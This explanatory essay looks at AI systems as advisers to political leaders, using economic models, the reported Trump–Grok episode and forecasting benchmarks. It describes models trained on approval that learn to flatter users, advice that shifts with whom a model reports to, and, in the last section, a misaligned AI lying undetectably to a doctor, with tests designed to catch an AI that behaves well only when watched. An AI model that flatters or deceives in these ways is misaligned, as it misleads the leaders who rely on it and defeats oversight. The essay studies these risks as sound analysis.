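Now suppose the economist overhears a remark that hints at the minister's view. If such hints match that view more than 62 percent of the time, the economist earns more by repeating the hint than by reporting the finding. At 90 percent, the economist has no financial reason to examine the accounts. The minister then gets a report that is right 66 percent of the time, less often than the minister's own impression.

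An employer could remove the temptation by paying the same wage whatever the report says, but then the economist would gain nothing by working hard. In Prendergast's theory, employers therefore have to give up some honesty to get more effort.

An AI doesn't need a bonus to study the accounts, so it could in principle escape this trade-off. But training a model to win approval can have the same effect as career pressure. When people rate answers they can't check, they may, like the minister, favor the ones that match what they already believe. The model may then learn to agree with people, including a minister who has never rewarded it for agreeing. A human flatterer might stop if the minister convincingly promised to reward dissent, but such a promise doesn't undo a model's training.

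But the minister can hide the hint more easily from an AI than from a human adviser. An economist who has worked for the minister for years usually knows the minister's opinions, but the minister can start a new conversation with an AI, describe the bank neutrally and not say who is asking. This works less well if the system remembers earlier conversations or its instructions identify its boss. In *Loyalty Capture*, changing whom the models reported to was enough to shift their advice. Hiding the hint also takes some discipline, and a leader who wants agreement won't bother.

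### Rulers who prefer loyal ministers to competent ones

Some leaders risk betrayal by their advisers as well as bad advice. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this problem in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In their model, a competent vizier, or chief minister, is better at judging which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed, and therefore when to join one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plotter asks a minister for help. Half of all plotters are strong and would succeed 90 percent of the time with the minister's help, while the rest are weak and would succeed 10 percent of the time. Joining a successful plot is worth 3 to the minister, joining a failed one costs 5, and staying loyal is worth 0. A minister who can't tell strong plotters from weak ones expects

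0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = −1

from joining, and stays loyal. A competent minister who recognizes a strong plotter expects

0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2

and joins. The two ministers are equally ambitious and face the same punishment, but only the competent one is dangerous. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers, especially weak and vulnerable ones, give up competence to get loyalty.

Elected leaders face a milder version of this risk. They rarely fear for their lives, but a capable finance minister may be the first to notice that the party is ready for a new prime minister, and may then seek the job. This gives leaders a reason to keep talented rivals at a distance.

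AI could change this problem more than it changes Prendergast's. An AI that met Barak's definition of obedience would have no aims beyond its instructions. It could work out which plots were likely to succeed but would have nothing to gain from joining them, so the ruler could have a competent adviser without fearing betrayal. Leaders might also listen to it more readily, because people who felt powerful in the power experiments seemed to treat experts as rivals, and an AI can't take the leader's job.

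But the ruler still has to trust the people who control the AI. An engineer who can edit its instructions could make it play down evidence of a plot. A more competent engineer could hide the change better, so the ruler faces the same choice between loyalty and competence when hiring engineers. The ruler faces it again when choosing a model. If a company in a rival country makes the best one, a cautious ruler may settle for a weaker model built at home.

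### Leaders who shut out their own officials

In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost looks for this kind of choice in real governments. He asks why leaders start conflicts that turn out badly for them, and combines data on national security institutions in many countries with detailed studies of China, India, Pakistan and the United States.

Governments differ in who can inform the leader and whether officials can inform one another. Jost calls a system integrated when the foreign ministry, military and intelligence services all have access to the leader and share information. In a siloed system, they report to the leader but are cut off from one another. In a fragmented system, the leader largely keeps them out of decisions. Jost finds that leaders with integrated systems are less likely to miscalculate, partly because agencies that compete and see one another's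 information have a chance to correct mistakes.

Integrated systems provide the best information, but leaders may still avoid them because they also give officials more power to punish the leader. Suppose the army says an invasion will take a week, and the foreign ministry warns that the neighbor's ally will join the war. If both agencies know that the leader heard the warning and the invasion fails, either can tell the legislature or a rival politician about the warning. A leader who worries about this can keep the agencies apart, but then nobody at the foreign ministry sees the army's plan in time to object.

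The comparison across countries can't prove that the institutions caused the mistakes. Leaders who distrust their officials may also be less experienced or more willing to gamble, and might have miscalculated anyway. The country studies help because they can trace what officials knew and whether it reached the leader, but they cover only a few governments.

An AI might give leaders some of the benefits of an integrated system without this risk. It could read the army's plan and the foreign ministry's warning together and point out that they conflict, without showing either agency the other's report. It also wouldn't resign in protest or brief a rival.

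But the AI's advice would still depend on what officials report. If the army's fuel depots are half empty, somebody has to inspect them and say so. If officers have learned to send only good news, the AI will read the same good news as the leader. An AI could infer some things from satellite images or public sources, but it couldn't make a frightened officer report candidly.

A private AI could even make matters worse, because leaders could more easily do without officials. A president who distrusts the foreign ministry may still call its experts because nobody else can explain the neighboring country. With a chatbot, the president can get a fluent explanation in seconds and skip the call. The president then misses any information the ministry had and the chatbot lacked, and the chance that an expert would raise a problem the president hadn't thought to ask about.

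### How private is advice from an AI?

A leader who fears a record of ignored warnings will care whether the conversation stays private. Suppose a leader is considering a policy that has a 60 percent chance of failing, and a candid adviser would warn against it. In invented units of political damage, a failure costs the leader 100, or 150 if the public learns that the leader ignored a warning. Dropping the policy costs 20. A leader who doesn't ask for advice goes ahead and expects to lose 60. If h is the chance that the leader would heed the warning, a leader who asks expects to lose

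20h + 0.6 × 150 × (1 − h) = 90 − 70h

This expected loss is less than 60 only if h is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Leaders who expect to heed a smaller share of warnings are better off not asking. If the warning is certain to stay secret, the expected loss is 60 − 40h, so asking never increases the loss and usually reduces it.

Secrecy would therefore increase uptake most among the leaders who are least likely to follow the advice. It would also reduce the pressure to follow it. A leader who ignores the warning loses 90 on average if there is a public record, compared with 60 if the warning stays secret. Leaders might have many more conversations with a private AI adviser but change fewer decisions per conversation.

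Advice from an AI is also less private than it feels. A prime minister who asks an aide a question in a corridor leaves no document, and the aide can misremember the answer or deny the conversation. A chatbot normally produces a word-for-word transcript, which the developer may store and hackers may steal. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. If a chief executive asks a chatbot whether a product is dangerous, the company's opponents in a lawsuit may try to get the answer.

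A government can stop the developer from seeing its conversations with a model by running the model on its own computers, but those conversations may still be public records. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes US National Archives guidance that federal agencies should keep AI prompts and results as records when they rely on them in decisions or official business. Each agency decides when personal convenience becomes official use, which leaves much open to disagreement. Automatically deleting the conversations would protect a leader from a hacker or a curious engineer, but it could break the law.

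### President Trump's questions to Grok

The best-known case of a leader consulting an AI raises all these problems, although little about it is certain. TIME magazine reported it on October 1 in Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026), TIME reported that President Trump met Elon Musk at the White House in December 2025 and spent hours asking Grok about his presidency, his legacy, and how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An unnamed official who was present said Grok called Maduro repressive and deeply unpopular and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate his downfall.

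US forces captured Maduro in Caracas on January 3, 2026, and many Venezuelans did celebrate. El Español's *Trump preguntó a Grok, la IA de Musk* (2026) reports that this impressed Trump, who, according to the official, concluded that Grok was "ingenious".

No evidence shows that Grok's answer influenced the decision to capture Maduro. El Español, a Spanish newspaper, points out that TIME did not report Grok recommending the operation. It also says that a special forces exercise Trump watched the previous June was practice for an assault on Maduro's bunker. If that is right, the military was preparing a raid about six months before the conversation. By December, the US was also striking Venezuelan boats that it linked to drug trafficking. Grok's answer could still have made Trump more confident about a plan he already favored, but one official's account of the conversation can't establish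 that.

The episode also reveals little about how much Trump wants candor. He reportedly heard that many people would welcome something his government was already preparing to do. The answer was accurate as far as it went, but it also suited him, so his admiration for Grok doesn't show how he would treat an accurate answer he disliked. The published accounts don't say whether he asked what could go wrong or who would govern Venezuela afterwards.

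The conversation wasn't private either. The owner of the company that makes Grok was in the room, and the public knows about the questions because someone who was there told a reporter. A leader who consults an AI adviser in front of other people still risks a leak, even if the AI has no reason to leak anything itself.

On October 28, two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump asking whether he had sought Grok's advice on his official duties (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They argued that any prompts he or his staff had submitted to chatbots for official purposes, and the answers, belonged to the United States. They called it "deeply troubling" that he had consulted Grok but not Congress about military action. They also mentioned an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons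 program. The US military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot that had misidentified the cargo. The Korea Times notes that this incident doesn't establish any role for Grok.

The lawmakers asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11. They wanted to know whether AI companies could keep or read the White House's prompts and use them to train models, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. They also asked about Trump's use of chatbots in front of people outside government, such as Musk.

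The White House replied through an unnamed official, whom The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* quotes from Politico: "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law." The reply doesn't establish whether Trump consulted Grok, or whether the White House considers chatbot conversations required records.

The lawmakers based their claim on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property. When they wrote, no court had endorsed their argument that the act covers chatbot conversations. According to IBTimes UK, the Justice Department issued an opinion in April 2026 that the whole act is unconstitutional, and opponents are challenging that position in federal court. An administration that accepts the opinion could say it keeps all required records even if it keeps few, because it would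 not consider the act's requirements binding.

Even if the lawmakers are right, the conversations would not immediately become public. The act lets a president restrict access to confidential exchanges with advisers for up to 12 years after leaving office. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as an adviser. If it doesn't, a president's conversations with an AI could become public sooner than the same conversations with a human adviser.

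Raskin and Garcia were in the minority when they wrote the letter and could not force the White House to brief them. Cortellessa's *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (2026) described the demand as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face if Democrats won the House. Democrats won the House and the Senate in November, and CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) says this will give them new powers over hearings and subpoenas. UNN's *Congress members demand that Trump preserve correspondence with artificial intelligence* says Raskin and Garcia are expected to lead the Judiciary and Oversight committees.

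The transcripts, if they exist, would show what Trump asked and whether Grok mentioned any risks. They would not show what he would have done without the answer, so they could not establish whether he heeded it. The dispute may lead some leaders to stop typing questions they would be embarrassed to see published, and others to have an aide ask for them or to use a personal account that the official records system doesn't capture.

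### AI advice as a public justification

President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea, by contrast, publicized an AI's answer himself. Critics had said that inviting officials from two investigative bodies to a cabinet meeting could undermine those bodies' independence. Lee replied on X that he had checked with Gemini, Google's AI model. His post caused an outcry, according to the Business Times opinion piece *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. Before taking office, Lee had said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis.

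An unwelcome answer can help a leader who asks an AI in private, because there may still be time to change the plan. But if the leader wants an answer to show critics, only one that supports the plan is useful, so publicity encourages opinion shopping. The public sees the answer the leader chose to post and may not know how the leader worded the question or how many times they asked it. There is no evidence that Lee asked more than once, but readers of his post had no easy way to rule it out.

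The public can protect itself to some extent because Gemini is widely available. A critic can ask it the same question, reworded to favor the other side, and publish the answer. If that answer supports the critic, the answer the leader received is weak evidence that the leader is right.

The hostile reaction to Lee's post suggests that a favorable answer from an AI doesn't yet settle a political argument. Human experts may still be more useful for that, since a former judge who defends the president's invitation puts their own reputation at risk. If voters came to trust AI answers more, leaders would gain more from publishing favorable ones and would have a stronger reason to prefer an AI that agrees with them.

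## Can a leader tell whether the advice was good?

Most clients can't recognize good advice, even afterwards, so they may keep an adviser who flatters them. A saver whose fund grew by 6 percent doesn't know what she would have earned with another adviser. One correct forecast, such as Grok's reported prediction that many Venezuelans would celebrate Maduro's downfall, doesn't prove much either. If an AI is equally likely to be right 60 percent or 70 percent of the time, one correct forecast raises the chance that it is the more accurate kind from 50 to 54 percent.

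### What keeps sellers of credence goods honest

A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Economists already distinguished search goods such as clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, from experience goods such as wine, which they can judge once they drink it.

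Car repair is the standard example of advice that is hard to judge. A mechanic can do too little, do more than the car needs, or charge for work that nobody did. Customers notice too little work because the car breaks down again, but they may never notice the other two. Similarly, advice to a leader to post too few troops on the border looks bad if the neighbor invades, but advice to post far too many looks good when nothing happens.

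*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out when the market alone keeps such sellers honest. Customers must be alike, and they must have the work done by the seller who made the diagnosis. There must also be either liability, meaning the seller has to fix the problem, or verifiability, meaning the customer can check what work the seller did.

If customers can verify which repair they received, prices can remove the mechanic's incentive to recommend the wrong one. Suppose a gasket costs the mechanic $50 and a new cooler $400. If the mechanic charges $150 for the gasket and $500 for the cooler, the profit is $100 either way, so the mechanic gains nothing by recommending the wrong repair. A flat AI subscription is somewhat similar because the developer earns the same whichever option the AI recommends, though the developer still wants the client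 to renew.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory on 936 people, who traded as buyers and sellers under 16 sets of rules. In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to make the market work. Liability did make it work much better, but verifiability had at most a minor effect. Letting buyers recognize sellers from earlier rounds also made little difference. Competition lowered prices, but without liability, sellers still often provided too little.

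This is discouraging because liability is the hardest of these safeguards to arrange for leaders. No adviser can promise that a war will go well, and a court would struggle to tell whether bad advice or bad luck caused a failure. The experiment also suggests that competition among AI developers may lower the price of advice without improving its quality.

Retail financial advice is a credence good too. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe an audit study in India in which as few as 5 percent of insurance agents' recommendations suited the client. They also cite models in which politicians are the experts and voters are the customers who can't judge the service. A leader is then the adviser's customer and the voters' expert. If voters can't tell whether a war was necessary, they can't easily punish a leader for ignoring an adviser who said it wasn't.

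### How long it takes to recognize a good adviser

Suppose a fund manager beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, which would be an exceptional record. The yearly difference varies by luck, with a standard deviation of 10 points. After n years, the uncertainty in the average (its standard error) is 10/√n points. Statisticians often ask for an average at least twice that large, a t-value of 2, before they rule out luck. That takes

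n = (2 × 10 / 2)² = 100 years

After ten years, there is still about a 26 percent chance that this manager is behind the market.

Confirming that a fund has a 2-percentage-point advantage in returns takes a century. Savers don't have to wait that long to judge a fund, because fees are visible and index funds provide a cheap benchmark. They can see on the first day that a fund charges 1 percentage point more than an index fund.

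There is no index fund for foreign policy, and the price of the advice says little about its quality. The leader's decisions are also few and unlike one another. Suppose an ordinary adviser is right 60 percent of the time, and the leader wants to know whether a new one is right 70 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, the leader needs

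n = ((1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1)² ≈ 180 cases

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. At four major decisions a term, 180 cases would take 45 terms. If the leader also had to measure the ordinary adviser's success rate, each adviser would need about 350 cases.

Even these figures hold only if somebody can grade every case. A leader who heeds a warning and cancels an invasion never finds out how it would have gone. The cases also have to be comparable, but an adviser who judges bank rescues well may judge border clashes poorly.

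### How well AI forecasters do

An AI can answer 180 questions in an afternoon, and developers can test it in ways that are impossible with people. They can ask it about a past crisis using only the information available at the time, whereas a human adviser can't forget how the crisis ended. They can also, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains, wipe the AI's memory and run it on the same questions again with different instructions.

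Two AIs can also answer the same questions, which makes a difference in their accuracy easier to detect. Suppose only the first AI is right on 20 percent of questions, and only the second is right on 10 percent. Detecting that 10-point difference takes about 230 questions if both AIs answer the same ones, compared with 350 for each AI if they answer different ones.

The best public evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, where questions eventually have answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, with a team made up of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the Pros, where zero means that the two did equally well:

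| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer 2026 gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual experts still had an advantage, since four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. But in September 2026 an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete.

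Another comparison uses superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned to collect new predictions in fall 2026.

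Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. Entrants are given that price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August did worse than the price, and that none beat it by more than luck could explain across so many tests. An AI can score well by staying close to the market's forecast, which is sensible but adds little to what a leader could look up.

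### Why good test scores may not carry over

A leader's most important questions usually have no market price, and secret plans have no news coverage. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) suggests how much this matters. On its 287 questions about past events, the best models matched the market consensus when they could search for information, but every model did worse than the market without search. Tests on past events can also overstate an AI's skill if later information leaks in, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as its reason for doubting claims of superhuman forecasting based on such tests.

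Leaders also need to know what a decision would cause, while most tournament questions are only about what will happen. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives the example of a policymaker deciding whether to back a pause in training the most advanced AI, who might ask for the chance of a serious accident with a pause and without one. But policymakers are more likely to back a pause when they are already worried, so the difference between the two forecasts would partly reflect existing danger rather than the effect of the pause.

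Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause always halves the risk:

| | Calm times | Dangerous times | All times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Policymaker backs a pause | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Risk of an accident with a pause | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| Risk of an accident without one | 10% | 40% | 11% |

Both figures in the last column are accurate forecasts, but a policymaker who relied on them would wrongly conclude that pausing makes accidents more likely. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, says its AI avoids this error when one person makes the decision, the AI has the full context, the decision will be made soon and it would be hard to reverse. Many decisions by heads of government don't meet all four conditions, because they need a cabinet's agreement or can be reversed.

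Yes-or-no questions can also hide large errors. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave about 30 models the early weeks of measles outbreaks in US states between 1928 and 1962, without saying what the numbers were, and asked for a range of likely values for later weeks. More capable models did better at forecasting two weeks ahead, but worse at 16 to 20 weeks. They detected the fast growth and raised the top of their ranges to follow it, but many outbreaks faded before getting that high.

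Suppose a health minister with 10,000 hospital beds asks two models whether an epidemic will require more. Both give a 30 percent chance, so they get the same score on a yes-or-no test. But one model's worst plausible case is 12,000 patients and the other's is 12 million, and the minister would prepare very differently for each. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that leaders often need a range of outcomes and the reasons behind it. Good Judgment has forecasting clients, so it has an interest in finding fault with the benchmark, but the benchmark does omit these. ForecastBench planned to add questions about ranges in fall 2026.

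Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, though they had chosen those cases because the growth had stopped or reversed. The pattern didn't appear for influenza, which grew less explosively. Naming the country and date fixed the problem for COVID-19, and a leader's adviser would normally have that information. But context made no difference for hyperinflation. In one Brazilian case, Claude Opus 4.6's answer included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilize prices, but its central forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

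Tests also use neutral questions, while a leader's wording often shows which answer the leader wants. The system in the leader's office may have private instructions that the tested version lacked. Checking the system's answer against other models helps only partly, because models share many of their errors.

### Judging how an AI advises

When nobody can grade the outcome, a leader can still judge how the adviser approached the question. Forethought's comparison of ideal advice with three chatbots' replies is an early attempt at this. Its author judged the chatbots on four scenarios:

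| Who is asking | What the author hoped for | Verdict on the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive deciding whether to pause AI development | Doubts about the rumors on competitors, and a question about what would make the executive pause | "Fairly bad": detailed strategy, few challenges to the process |
| Senate aide choosing health bills to prioritize | Advice on bills that could pass, plus a separate, open mention of an unglamorous pandemic bill | A couple mentioned the pandemic bill, but only in passing |
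| OpenAI executive dividing computing power among teams | Questions about the executive's constraints, and a warning not to rush | Too opinionated and too detailed |
| Product manager thinking of a new career | Questions about the reasons, and a mention of work that benefits others | Acceptable |

The author's ideal replies were often specific. One suggests that the chief executive could pause for 90 days to investigate the anomalies and set criteria in advance for resuming. Staff can check whether an answer includes a suggestion like this without knowing whether a pause would turn out well.

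The exercise reflects one person's judgment, so it is more useful as a sketch of a method than as evidence about the chatbots. Another expert might have preferred the detailed analysis, especially for a client who had already thought about the process. The exercise also doesn't show that people who get the ideal advice make better decisions. An AI could learn to question the process every time and still be wrong about the facts.

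A less subjective test is to change something that shouldn't affect the advice and check whether the advice changes. So and Imas varied whom a model reported to, and they didn't need to know the right budget to find a bias. A leader's staff could write two versions of each of 200 dilemmas, one in which the leader likes a plan and one in which the leader dislikes it. If the AI's recommendation changed to match the leader's preference in 80 of the 200 pairs, the staff would know it was deferring too much. They would also have to repeat identical questions, because a model's answers vary somewhat by chance.

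A leader can ask an AI the same question in separate conversations, stating a different preference each time, to see whether the advice changes. This would be hard to do with a human adviser, who would remember the first version. But the test can't catch an AI that gives the same bad advice whatever the leader wants.

### Why feeling convinced is a poor guide

Without a track record, a leader may judge an adviser by how convincing it is, which is risky with AI. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The AI adviser in the malaria charity experiment, however, barely affected how much people gave, but it had mostly adapted its suggestions to their plans. An AI's influence may therefore depend heavily on whether its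 developer or instructions direct it to persuade.

Persuasiveness helps the leader only if the adviser is more persuasive when right than when wrong. Suppose two advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, and each convinces the leader in 80 percent of the cases where it is right. The clumsy adviser also convinces the leader in 20 percent of the cases where it is wrong, so advice that convinces the leader is right about 90 percent of the time. The eloquent adviser convinces the leader in 70 percent of the cases where it is wrong, so its convincing advice is right about 73 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the 70 percent for all its advice.

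### How much to tell an AI that may be misaligned

A leader who can't tell whether an AI is trustworthy can limit the damage by limiting what the AI knows. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this choice with a medical example. A doctor knows from past data that a risky treatment would help 40 of every 100 patients, but not which 40. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and treating nobody is worth 0. Without more information, the doctor treats nobody, since treating all 100 would be worth 40 − 60 = −20.

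The doctor could give an AI another fact about the patients, such as a detail of their diet, that splits them into groups of 40 and 60. Suppose the 40 are exactly the patients who need treatment. A helpful AI tells the doctor, who treats them and gains 40. A malicious AI claims that none of the 40 need treatment, but two-thirds of the 60 do. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, which matches the past data, so the doctor can't detect the lie. The doctor treats the 60 and loses 60.

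A compromise is to reveal a fact that singles out just under 20 patients. The AI can still lie about them, but it can't persuade the doctor to treat everyone else. It would have to claim that at least half of the other 80-plus patients need treatment, which is more than 40, and the doctor knows that only 40 patients do.

| What the AI learns | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
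| A fact that singles out just under 20 patients | About +20 | About −20 |
| A fact that splits patients into 40 and 60 | +40 | −60 |

If the doctor treats the best and worst cases as the only possibilities, the compromise beats telling the AI nothing if the best case is more than 50 percent likely. Revealing the 40–60 split adds 20 to the best case but takes another 40 off the worst, so it is worth doing only if the best case is more than two-thirds likely.

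The protection comes from the past data, which leaders often lack. A tax authority that knows how many companies cheat can catch an AI that accuses far too many. A president deciding whether to invade a country has no such total to check the AI's claims against. Telling the AI less can also make honest advice worse, and Forethought criticized the chatbots partly for giving detailed answers without enough context.

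Fudenberg and Liang contrast their approach with a 2024 proposal by Chen and others to test an AI without letting it know which tasks are real. If the AI can't remember earlier tasks and the tests are frequent enough, a misaligned AI either reveals that it is misaligned or behaves well to avoid detection. A finance minister's staff could change the names and dates in old budget questions and mix them with current ones. It would be much harder to invent a nuclear crisis that an AI with access to the news and intelligence reports could mistake for a real one.
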